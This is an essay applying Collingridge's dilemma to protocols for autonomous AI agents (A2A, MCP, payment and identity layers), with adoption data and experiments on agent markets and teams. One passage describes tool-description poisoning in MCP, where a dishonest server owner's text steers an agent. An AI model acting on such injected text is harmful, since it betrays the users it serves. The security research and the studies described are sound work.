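# The Collingridge dilemma in ecosystems of autonomous AI agents

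## The dilemma and the agent systems it is applied to

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive and slow. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out the problem in 1980. It now applies to AI agents, programs in which an AI model plans and carries out actions towards a goal with little human direction. Companies have begun to let these agents find, instruct and pay one another, and are settling the shared rules before many such dealings have taken place.

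Eon, a cloud data company, ran into a small version of the problem in 2026. Its assistant, Buzz, takes questions in plain language and passes them to specialist agents. Three of those specialists had to run outside Buzz's own service, so the engineers connected them through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol (a shared set of message formats and rules) that lets agents discover one another and delegate tasks. The right answer often depended on who was asking, since "active customer" can mean different things in different teams and regions. But A2A had no standard place to identify that person, as Rachel Neriya Schifter reported in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. So the engineers put the user's identity in a field that A2A provides for grouping messages into conversations, and the specialist's software read it from there.

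That works because Eon owns both ends. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for 400 pumps at a negotiated price. The supplier needs to know that the manufacturer sent this agent and authorized it to spend that much. The manufacturer needs similar assurance about whatever accepts the order. A2A supports the usual ways of logging in, but it doesn't specify who may vouch for an agent or how far the agent may commit its owner. CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026) found the same gap in the other main agent protocol.

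Adding an identity field to A2A would be fairly easy today, but deciding what it should contain is harder. Rao Surapaneni, who helped launch A2A at Google, said in Workday's *The Rise of Agent-to-Agent Protocols* that early work stayed inside single companies, where one sign-on covers everything, and that trade between companies would come next. So the frauds and disputes that would show what the field must contain have probably not happened yet, or have been rare. By the time they are common, many firms may be running private workarounds like Eon's, and each would have to undo its own.

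Collingridge's dilemma is that early on, too little can be known about a technology's harmful consequences to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, and that the same process makes the technology hard to change. The result is usually called entrenchment. Other systems, firms and habits have adapted to the technology, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge proposed remedies such as keeping options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

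### Agents and what connects them

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways agents differ from other software. Unlike a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, an agent acts directly on the world, for instance on a flight-booking site. An agent can also adapt to instructions that leave much unspecified, while a conventional program does one defined job.

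An agent ecosystem consists of many agents with different owners, together with the protocols, registries, models and services they rely on. A registry is a public directory for finding agents or tool servers. A tool server is a program that lets agents perform an operation, such as searching a stock database.

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for shared technical systems and protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with the world. They compare it to traffic lights and roundabouts, which govern how drivers interact, as opposed to driver training, which improves the individual driver. They want this infrastructure to include identity binding, which authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. In 2025, they found no authentication system for interactions between agents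 comparable to the logins that people use.

### One order, step by step

The order for 400 pumps passes through several layers, each with its own protocols.

The first step is discovery, in which the purchasing agent gets the supplier's agent card, a machine-readable file that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. By default the card sits at a fixed path on the supplier's web domain (Rijo 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*), so an agent that already knows the supplier can fetch it. An agent looking for a supplier it does not know needs a registry, and A2A defines no standard way to query one. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that took over A2A from Google, still listed registry work as a future task when it reviewed the protocol's first year.

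To delegate work, the purchasing agent then logs in by one of the methods on the card and sends a message. The supplier's agent can answer at once or open a task, which has its own identifier so that the purchaser can follow it. The task may pause while the supplier's agent waits for more information or a credential, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The purchaser must obtain any missing credential outside A2A.

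To fill the order, the supplier's agent must check stock and prices. It does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open protocol that connects agents to tools and data. In a tool call, as Rijo (2026) describes it in *Explaining MCP*, the software around the model requests a list of available operations from a remote system, invokes one and receives a structured answer. MCP and A2A both carry requests from an agent, but Eon's team distinguishes them by who decides what an answer means. An MCP server returns rows of data for the caller to interpret, whereas an A2A agent receives a question and works out which data to use and what the terms mean.

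Payment is the least settled of the four steps. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is a framework that does not tie the parties to one means of payment. Two rival schemes cover retail purchases, and France's competition authority compared them in an opinion of July 2026. A merchant using Google's Universal Commerce Protocol publishes a file listing what its shop can do, whereas one using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, applies to join a programme and submits its catalogue. The two schemes do not work with each other, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

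| Layer | What happens in the pump order | Protocols | Launched by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The purchasing agent finds the supplier's agent | A2A agent cards; Agentic Resource Discovery | Google; Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face |
| Delegation | It hands over the order and follows its progress | A2A | Google |
| Tools | The supplier's agent checks stock and prices | MCP | Anthropic |
| Payment | Money moves | Agent Payments Protocol; Universal Commerce Protocol; Agentic Commerce Protocol; x402 (cryptocurrency) | Google; Google with retailers and payment firms; OpenAI and Stripe; Coinbase |
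| Identity | Each side checks whom the other agent acts for | None agreed; Personal Agent Protocol in draft | Meta and Sierra |

The identity row applies to all the others. In October 2026, Meta and the start-up Sierra published version 0.1 of their Personal Agent Protocol, which covers how a person's agent proves its identity to outside websites and obtains permission to act there. Christopher Daden, chief AI officer at Criteria Corp, called it the first concrete mechanism for stating who assigned an agent and what it may do (葉, 2026, *跨系統AI時代來臨 科技巨頭力推A2UI與PAP開放標準*). The protocol would more obviously help a consumer's shopping agent than two companies' agents haggling over pumps.

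Throughout the order, the purchaser sees only what the supplier's agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. This is a large part of why interactions between agents are harder to predict than the behaviour of one agent. A developer can test a single agent before release, but what two agents do together also depends on a model, instructions and tools that belong to another firm and may change next week. A hundred agents can also form 4,950 different pairs. Chan and colleagues conclude that training agents to follow their users' instructions is useful but does not fully determine how different agents will deal with one another.

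The protocols do not yet make up for this. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 of them and found that most handle the transport and structure of messages better than agreement on their meaning. Two agents can exchange valid messages about an "urgent" order and still act on different ideas of urgency.

### Who made the protocols and who governs them

Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024. The project's documentation, Model Context Protocol (2026), compares it to a USB-C port, one standard socket that replaces many special cables. OpenAI, a direct competitor, added MCP to its kit for building agents in March 2025 and to ChatGPT's developer mode that September (Dubach, *MCP vs A2A in 2026*).

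Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies, and in June it gave the specification, development kits and tools to the Linux Foundation. By then, Google counted more than 100 supporting companies. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic gave MCP to it. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. On 17 August, Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A would join MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) confirmed the move ten days later.

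One foundation therefore hosts both the main protocol for tools and the main one for delegation. The A2A project presents this arrangement as protection against control by a single vendor. That seems fair for the text of the standards, but a large company can still decide which parts of a standard its own products support, and the arrangement does not cover the layers where no standard dominates.

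The contest in those layers is still open. Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, launched Agentic Resource Discovery in the summer of 2026, and Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists several more entrants, from IBM, Cisco and others. She writes that the winner matters because whoever controls how agents find services influences which services they find. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described the competition to her as a "land grab", and Edwards (2026) used the same phrase two months later in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*. But in late November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) described rival AI companies as working together on protocols for agents.

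### How much use the protocols get

MCP is heavily used. Developers have published more than 10,000 public MCP servers, according to 葉. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users more than doubled in August 2026 alone and reached 98 times their January level. The foundation has an interest in good news about its own protocol, and the 98-fold figure depends on how low usage was in January. However, a low January level would not easily explain the doubling in August.

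The position of A2A is less clear, because most of the figures measure support rather than use. More than 150 organisations back it, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud platforms. But backing a protocol takes little effort, and a cloud platform can support one that few of its customers use. A better measure comes from APIs.io, a directory of companies that offer programming interfaces. Its page *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers that serve an agent card at the standard address, of which 258, or 61 per cent, conform to version 1.0.0. The list is a fair guide to how many agents outsiders can find and call, but the total number of A2A agents is certainly higher, because it omits those that run only inside a company, where Surapaneni placed most of the early activity.

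A much bleaker claim also circulates that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. Rijo gives this figure in a picture caption, but its original source is untraced. Because it is unclear which firms were counted or what qualified as use, the figure is too unreliable to weigh in any decision.

The commerce protocols are barely in use. In May 2026, four months after the launch of the Universal Commerce Protocol, the firm Originality.ai scanned more than 3 million websites and found 26 that had implemented it.

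These differences matter when deciding whether to intervene, because parts of the ecosystem are at different stages of the dilemma. Changing MCP already disrupts thousands of servers, but there is considerable experience to guide the change. Changing how agents pay or prove whom they act for would disrupt almost nobody, but hardly anyone yet knows which change is needed.

### What can become entrenched

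Chan and colleagues' term "agent infrastructure" covers both running systems and written protocols. To judge how hard a change would be, it helps to consider the two separately, along with something the term leaves out.

Infrastructure in the narrower sense means the systems running now, such as MCP servers, registries, and the A2A support in the big cloud platforms. Changing it requires rebuilding or moving services while customers are using them.

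A standard is a written agreement that defines fields and message formats. Editors can change the text in an afternoon, but everyone whose software follows the old version then has to update it. Revisions to both MCP and A2A in 2026 broke older programs.

A dependency exists when one party relies on something particular that another party supplies, whether or not a standard mentions it. Eon has several. Buzz chooses between outside agents by the descriptions on their cards, so a supplier can change which agent gets a question by rewording its card, without any change to A2A. The workaround for user identity is another dependency. Under version 1.0 of A2A, a client should not send a conversation identifier of its own making unless it knows how the receiving server will treat it. Eon knows because it wrote the server. A customer who used the same workaround with someone else's agent would depend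 on how that agent's developer chose to handle these identifiers, and might not notice the dependency until the developer changed that handling.

The largest dependency is on the companies behind the agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited in the French competition authority's opinion. The authority recommended that the industry develop its standards openly, so that no dominant company controls them, and that users be able to switch agents without significant loss of information or functionality. The second recommendation is needed too, because a company that has tuned its prompts, tests and stored history to one provider's model depends on that provider whichever protocol carries the messages.

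## Collingridge's own method for deciding without knowing the effects

Collingridge's 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*, sets out the dilemma and then proposes a way of deciding while a technology's effects are still unknown. Genus and Stirling reviewed the use of his work in responsible innovation, a field that tries to steer research towards public needs. They found many citations of the dilemma but little engagement with the rest of his argument.

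Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or what cars would do to the air. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge thought most attempts to escape the dilemma relied on better prediction and were hopeless. One such attempt was Bayesian decision theory, in which a person gives each possible outcome a probability and picks the action with the best expected result. Collingridge objected that early in a technology's life nobody can list the possible outcomes, so nobody can assign them probabilities. He called this deciding under ignorance, as opposed to deciding under risk.

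Collingridge based his alternative on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by exposing errors in its theories. He thought that because nobody can prove in advance that a decision about a new technology is right, people should prefer corrigible decisions, whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. He gave this rule in three versions that he regarded as equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. He also wanted people to keep monitoring a decision's real consequences for mistakes, even after the technology had become entrenched.

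The method works only if someone can tell how correctable a system is without knowing what will go wrong with it. Collingridge argued in *Critical Decision Making* (1982) that this is possible. He imagined a controller who must choose which of two systems to run in an unpredictable environment. The controller cannot tell which will produce better results, but can compare how easily each one responds to adjustment. The same is partly true of agent protocols. Nobody knows which frauds purchasing agents will fall for, but the engineers who maintain A2A can work out what kinds of software would stop working if they changed a field in the protocol.

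### Four tests of a decision

Control cost is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision has turned out to be mistaken. Often nobody knows it beforehand, and in that case Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because whoever abandons them loses less. Nuclear power, one of his main cases, does badly on this test, since the owner pays for most of a power station before it sells any electricity. He did not pretend that correctable systems were cheap. A buyer usually pays more at the start in order to pay less for mistakes later. (Confusingly, in one passage that Croy quotes, he uses "control costs" for that initial price as well.)

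Response time runs from making a mistake to correcting it, so it includes the time taken to discover the mistake. Lead in petrol, a pollutant Collingridge studied, shows that discovery and correction can be decades apart. When the United States held a one-day hearing on leaded petrol in 1925, many experts warned of the likely effects on health, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and a European agreement led to a further phase-out from 1998 to 2005. The first warnings came almost at once, so nearly all of the response time came after them.

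A decision is insensitive to error when people can find and fix a mistake quickly and the wrong choice leaves them not much worse off than the right one would have. In a recent example from electricity planning, the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the grid in an age of uncertain demand growth*, consultants Shana Ramirez and Arne Olson argue that grid rules should work across a range of outcomes because demand forecasts will remain imperfect. Such a plan may not be the best for any particular level of demand, but it is tolerable at most levels.

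Keeping options open means having more than one technology to turn to. Collingridge favoured systems made of many small units over those made of a few very large ones, and accepted the loss of some economies of scale. The economist John Kay draws a similar lesson from Stanley Jevons, who concluded in an exemplary 1865 study that Britain would be unable to meet its future needs for coal. Kay advises giving up on such forecasts and developing as many uncorrelated options as possible.

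It matters that the options are uncorrelated, because five nuclear stations of the same design are closer to one option than to five. Croy adds that counting options makes little sense, because every decision closes some and opens others. A decision-maker needs options that would be useful if the present choice failed, and identifying them requires some idea of how it might fail.

### What gets in the way

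Collingridge knew that people rarely decide this way, and he named several obstacles. The best known is entrenchment. His example is again the car, which so much else now depends on.

Competition between companies, countries or blocs is another obstacle, although it sometimes produces more alternatives. Genus and Stirling explain that when everyone takes one technology to be the future, rivals compete to improve it, stop looking for anything else and become less willing to question it.

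Collingridge found the hedging circle in energy planning. Suppose planners must decide how much generating capacity a region will need in fifteen years. They fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they make generous assumptions about economic growth and demand. The industry can build little except large central power stations, so hedging against a shortage means ordering more of them. Once the stations are running, electricity is plentiful and consumers adjust to it, perhaps by installing electric heating, so demand rises. The planners see that demand has grown much as they forecast, and they start the next forecast from the higher figure.

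Some of the demand for electricity exists only because the region built large power stations. If it had built fewer, consumers would have adjusted to that too. But as long as planners count only a failure to supply as a mistake, another large station seems safe, and insulation or small local generators seem risky.

The hedge can be expensive when the demand does not arrive. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) recounts that forecasts from the late 1960s and early 1970s predicted serious electricity shortages in the American Pacific Northwest by the 1980s. Demand there had grown by 7 per cent a year for twenty years, doubling about every ten years, and forecasters assumed that this would continue. Washington's public power system began building five nuclear plants. Its bondholders included ordinary people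 saving for retirement, and their investments later lost nearly 90 per cent of their value, according to Infrastructure News' *Just how expensive could it be if we get electricity demand wrong*. RMI, an American energy research organisation, reports that electricity customers in the United States spend billions of dollars a year on plants built for demand that never came.

An agent protocol could go through the same circle. A cloud platform adds support for it in case customers want it. Customers then build on it because the platform supports it, and the platform's managers take the resulting traffic as proof that they forecast correctly. The traffic is weak evidence that this protocol suits those customers better than another would have.

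Expert dogmatism makes all of this harder to notice. Collingridge thought experts tend to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations that commission their work. He blamed the conditions they work under. Some interests can afford far more expertise than others, secrecy rules protect important facts from criticism, and a few people can come to dominate a field. Genus and Stirling call this last condition the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. That helps explain why the warnings of 1925 took so long to have any effect. Collingridge wanted a system designed for disagreement among experts, and he saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates as long as others could challenge them.

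His last obstacle is scale. Its signs are long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Large projects can be cheap to run per unit of output, but mistaken ones take longer and cost more to correct. Long lead times also make forecasts both more important and less reliable. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the most recent expansion of an American nuclear plant took nearly two decades, so its planners had to guess what people would need twenty years later.

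### The questions applied to a change in A2A

The table turns each test and obstacle into a question about the proposal from the opening section, a standard field in A2A that identifies the person or company an agent acts for.

| Test or obstacle | Question | Applied to an identity field in A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Control cost | If this is wrong, who has to change what? | Everyone whose software reads or writes the field has to update it. |
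| Response time | How soon would anyone notice, and how long would a fix take? | A false identity might go unnoticed until a company disputes an invoice. |
| Insensitivity to error | How much harm does the mistake do while it lasts? | Little if the field only labels a message, much if suppliers accept it as authority to spend. |
| Open options | What could people use instead? | An optional field leaves room for rival schemes, such as the Personal Agent Protocol. |
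| Entrenchment | What have people already built around the present arrangement? | Private workarounds like Eon's, in unknown numbers. |
| Competition | Are rivals trying different answers or racing along one path? | No identity scheme dominates yet, so different answers are still possible. |
| Hedging circle | Do people use it because they need it, or because someone supplied it just in case? | Cloud platforms support A2A whether or not their customers use it, so support proves little. |
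| Dogmatism | Who has both the knowledge and the freedom to find fault? | Many of those who know A2A best probably work for companies that promote it. |
| Scale and lead time | Can someone try it on a small scale first? | Two companies can test a field between themselves. |

Most of these answers favour an optional field that a few pairs of companies try before anyone requires it. The entrenchment row is a reason to start those trials soon. The table cannot show how large the control cost would be, so someone would have to measure it.

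I think the insensitivity row is the most important, because it separates two decisions that a standards committee could easily take together. Adding a label is easy to correct, but telling suppliers that they may rely on it when they ship 400 pumps is much harder to correct, because the pumps will be gone by the time anyone finds the flaw.

### Objections and replies

Croy identified a gap in the method. Correctability costs money, so someone has to decide how much to buy, and that depends on how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew to look for it or had the means. If the mistakes turn out to be trivial, the money is wasted. Collingridge answered that one can judge flexibility from the system alone, but such judgments only rank systems by flexibility and don't establish what that flexibility is worth.

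Croy proposes, more modestly, that developers make sure some of the alternatives they pursue are corrigible, and rely more on prediction as experience accumulates. He points out that prediction comes in degrees, and that people in 1990 could foresee the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could foresee those of petrol cars. Agents are closer to the electric car, at least where the harm is fraud or overspending, which companies have dealt with for a long time. Some ways of keeping a system correctable, such as making a field optional, take so little work that developers can justify them without a forecast. Running two complete payment systems side by side would need a better argument.

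In 1984, Johnston made the more philosophical objection that Collingridge separates technology from society, as if society controlled technology from outside. In *Responsible design*, Kiran (2012) also rejects this separation and proposes that technology and society define each other. In *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism*, Kiran (2012) discusses telecare in Dutch homes and warns that designers who ignore how a technology gets its meaning and function in practice may choose a strategy that backfires. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) compare the outsider's view to an engineer's view of a machine tool.

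Collingridge replied to Johnston in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find this somewhat defensive, though they agree that his work connects inflexible technologies with the closed dealings between policymakers and large firms that promote them. The critics have a point about agents, because Eon's engineers gave A2A's conversation field a new purpose while using it, which nobody controlling the protocol from outside had planned. But this mainly affects who will find and correct mistakes, and is no reason to make corrections difficult.

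Collingridge is weaker on who should decide. He wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but as Genus and Stirling point out, he did not explain how to identify them beforehand or how they could influence decisions against more powerful interests. In 1992 he did write that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. That answers part of the objection, but a group with a veto can also block a correction, which lengthens the response time. In *Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment for inclusive and responsible research*, Ribeiro, Bengtsson and colleagues (2018) treat this as a separate dilemma about how to match innovation to the values and needs of different publics. Even perfect foresight would not settle it, since a supplier may want an identity field that names the individual buyer when the buyer does not.

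Collingridge favoured small steps, but Genus and Stirling concede that problems such as climate change may need large and urgent ones. They suggest that small steps can add up to a big change, though they accept that the tension remains. Liebert and Schmidt warn that if people took his criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether. That would follow if a technology had to meet the criteria before anyone could develop it. The criteria are less drastic when used to compare alternatives, because people still have to choose one.

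### How the dilemma fares against past cases

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the dilemma with about forty years of experience in managing environmental and safety risks. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he treats knowledge and control as varying separately. Knowledge means understanding the risks and their causes, and control means having the technical skill, legal authority and political support to act on them. Collingridge expected knowledge to improve over time as control declined, but Parson found cases where one was strong enough early on to make up for weakness in the other.

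Most of the successes involved new technologies that did harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits known pollutants. Advocates of regulation often failed once or twice at first, but they tended to win later, as the pollution grew and engineers showed that they could reduce it at moderate cost. Parson adds that this counts as success only where the environment can withstand the delay.

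Nuclear power and civil aviation succeeded for a different reason. Serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so knowledge about them is limited. But technically competent organisations run the equipment, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Parson gives zero projected radiation deaths for the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. For Chernobyl he gives roughly 35 deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 projected from cancer. He compares these figures with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone.

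This is awkward for Collingridge, who saw nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma. But Parson's figures concern safety, and Collingridge also objected to the industry's scale, lead times and control costs. Washington's bondholders, for example, lost most of their money without any accident. Parson also warns that a few decades may be too short to judge rare disasters, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons remain unresolved.

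Parson's remaining possible successes involve research that some experts feared could end in catastrophe: early genetic engineering, experiments to make dangerous flu viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders. Nobody could estimate the risks authoritatively, but funding agencies and small communities of scientists could pause or restrict the work. He concedes that the good outcomes so far may have been luck.

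The difficult cases also fall into three groups. The first consists of harms with a newly discovered cause, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer. The chemicals were already in wide use when scientists identified this damage in the 1970s, and honest scientific doubt became mixed up with the sellers' arguments. In the second group, the harm depends on how people respond. For example, people drive more when cars use less fuel, which can cancel up to a third of the saving. The third group consists of loosely defined technologies, where one name covers very different activities. Parson includes artificial intelligence here, and warns that rules for such a broad category can restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

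Agent ecosystems do not fit neatly into any one of these groups. Impersonation and unauthorised spending are familiar harms in a new setting, so existing tools such as spending limits and audits should help. Interactions among many agents are closer to the cases that depend on people's responses, except that software responds as well. Agents' effects may be easier to control than to predict, because three companies hold most of the market and could build in layers of protection, much as airlines do. Those protections would not cover agents that a company runs on its own servers with an openly available model.

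Where waiting is too dangerous, Parson wants regulators to act before they know exactly which controls they need, then tighten, loosen or redirect those controls as they learn. He also wants risk assessors to speculate more about how people might want to use a new capability, and technical agencies to have more power to decide what the rules cover. He accepts that this moves authority from elected bodies to experts. Collingridge, given his view of experts, would probably have asked who would check them.

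Supporters of "permissionless innovation" think people should be free to try new technologies without asking a regulator first. They argue from the dilemma that if nobody can foresee the harms, early rules will mostly prevent useful experiments, and that people will adapt to problems as they appear. Collingridge also distrusted prediction and favored trial and error, but he did not expect technologies to stay correctable by themselves. His worry seems justified for shared protocols, because a company often cannot adapt alone. A supplier that discovers a flaw in the identity field must keep accepting the field as long as its customers' agents use it, or turn away their orders.

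## Finding out early what interacting agents will do

Collingridge's dilemma starts from ignorance of a technology's effects, but people can discover some effects of interacting agents much sooner than others. In the order for 400 pumps, if the supplier's stock server answers anyone who calls it, one engineer can find that flaw on the first day. If the purchasing agent always accepts the first offer, nobody will notice until several suppliers' agents bid against each other. If thousands of purchasing agents react to the same news in the same way, they can cause a shortage that no trial with ten agents would produce. And if manufacturers stop training human buyers because agents do the buying, they may take years to find out what they have lost.

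### Flaws in single components

MCP's developers wrote in the first version's documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2024) that the core protocol did not yet include authentication (checking who is calling) or authorization (checking what the caller may do), but that they were considering ways to add them. They also warned in the *Specification* (Model Context Protocol, 2024) that tools can run arbitrary code and that the protocol itself could not enforce its security principles, which left enforcement to whoever built each server or application.

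Public warnings about tool descriptions came within five months of the launch. An agent's model chooses a tool based on an ordinary-language description written by the server's owner, so a dishonest owner can influence what the agent does. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) made this danger public on 1 April and named products from Anthropic, OpenAI and others as susceptible. The programmer Simon Willison took up the warning on 9 April, the day Google announced A2A. He attributed the danger to a general weakness of language models, their tendency to act on any sufficiently convincing text that reaches them.

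The developers responded in March 2025 with a revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), that added a framework based on OAuth, a common standard for letting a program have limited access to an account without the password. But the framework was still optional that November, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025). In that month's main specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), the developers advised treating descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server.

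For *Exposed by Design*, the independent security researcher Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources for MCP servers on the public internet, confirmed 640 and tested 414. As of July 2026, 380 of the 414 (91.8 per cent) lacked OAuth authentication.

That figure may include servers that lack OAuth but still require a key or some other credential. In the only scan that counted servers whose tools required no credentials at all, Padilla found 106 among 464, or 23 per cent. The sample behind the OAuth figure probably also leaned towards open servers. The count of 640 excluded servers that answered first contact with an authentication error, and if all 226 of the confirmed but untested servers had OAuth, the share without it would fall to 59 per cent.

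Padilla blames the defaults more than careless developers. MCP's designers mainly planned for servers on the user's own computer, where the operating system keeps strangers out, and the easiest way to put a server on the internet produces one without a login. Padilla adds that internet connections came later, but the March 2025 list of changes mentions an earlier method of connecting over the web, so developers could expose their servers from the first version. Elasticsearch and Redis, two systems for storing and searching data, had also shipped without a login by default, and their users later had to repair the damage on a large scale.

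This is hard to reconcile with the claim that ignorance is the obstacle. At the end of 2024, people knew about the missing login, and requiring one would have disrupted very few existing servers. In Parson's terms, both knowledge and control were available. Yet twenty months later, most of the servers Padilla tested lacked the standard remedy. The developers probably had reasons to wait, since a mandatory login makes a new protocol harder to try.

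Elasticsearch and Redis had already shown what happens when popular software is open by default, so more research would have added little. Somebody had to make the safe setting the default and, as Padilla recommends, require developers to turn it off deliberately. A defender of Collingridge could fairly answer that knowing about the flaw did not reveal its eventual scale. Few people would have predicted at the launch that by May 2026 the scanning company Censys could find more than 21,000 MCP addresses on the public internet.

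Tests of single components are quick and need few resources, but their results soon become outdated. Of the servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 41.6 per cent had disappeared three days later. Outside testers also cannot reach servers that run only on someone's laptop or inside a company. Even if a purchasing agent and a supplier's agent each pass every test separately, they can still perform badly together.

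### Small groups of agents

Researchers can study how agents deal with each other by building an artificial market and letting them trade in it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft did this with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. The businesses were invented restaurants and building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid. The market was fairly large, but each purchase involved only one customer and the few businesses its agent contacted.

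The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's gain:

U = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, F is 1 if the purchase meets all of it and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. They set V at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and a meal that costs $20 on average, so that V is $40. Getting both for $18 leaves the customer $22 better off. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer is $18 worse off.

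When the search returned only the three best matches, the better models brought customers' total gain close to the highest possible. With ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to a hundred lowered that gain by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

The most striking result was that agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, although the mildest case they report is 4.5-fold. In a pump market like this, a supplier would gain more from a faster server than from a better price. The market operator could remove most of that advantage by holding all offers until a deadline, which is easy to arrange before suppliers have invested in speed.

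The same leading models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results. An engineer who tested only whether list order affected the agents' choices would have concluded that they compared their options fairly.

The experiment had no real customers, and neither side learned from one purchase to the next. Its models date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's agents. But the software is public, so anyone can run the same test on newer models.

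Agents that share a goal can also do worse than one agent alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. They repeated each combination of model and set-up about thirty times. In one job, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

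Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Even if it sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In another job, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Someone who tested only the news job would have thought that Mythos Preview was the model least affected by working in a team.

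The programmers in the teams tended to stay within their own part of the job. They were less likely than a single agent to run the finished software as a whole, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed patients. To check whether this explained the gap, the researchers compared runs in which agents had tested, noticed and tried to fix problems to the same degree. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage on the hospital job shrank from 24 points to 4 in these runs. The explanation fitted the news job less well.

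Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

These results come only from Claude models, and another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour. Both programming jobs came from earlier work that had already found a gap, so they show how such gaps arise but not how common they are. All nine agents also had the same owner, who could appoint a safety lead, whereas no one has that authority over both a manufacturer's agent and a supplier's agent.

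*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator acting for everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, while coordinators achieved 64 per cent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

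Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82 per cent in teams of four to 25 per cent in teams of sixteen. With Sonnet 5, it fell from 66 to 10 per cent. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause, but anyone who tested only teams of four would have greatly overestimated how many agents would act in the larger teams.

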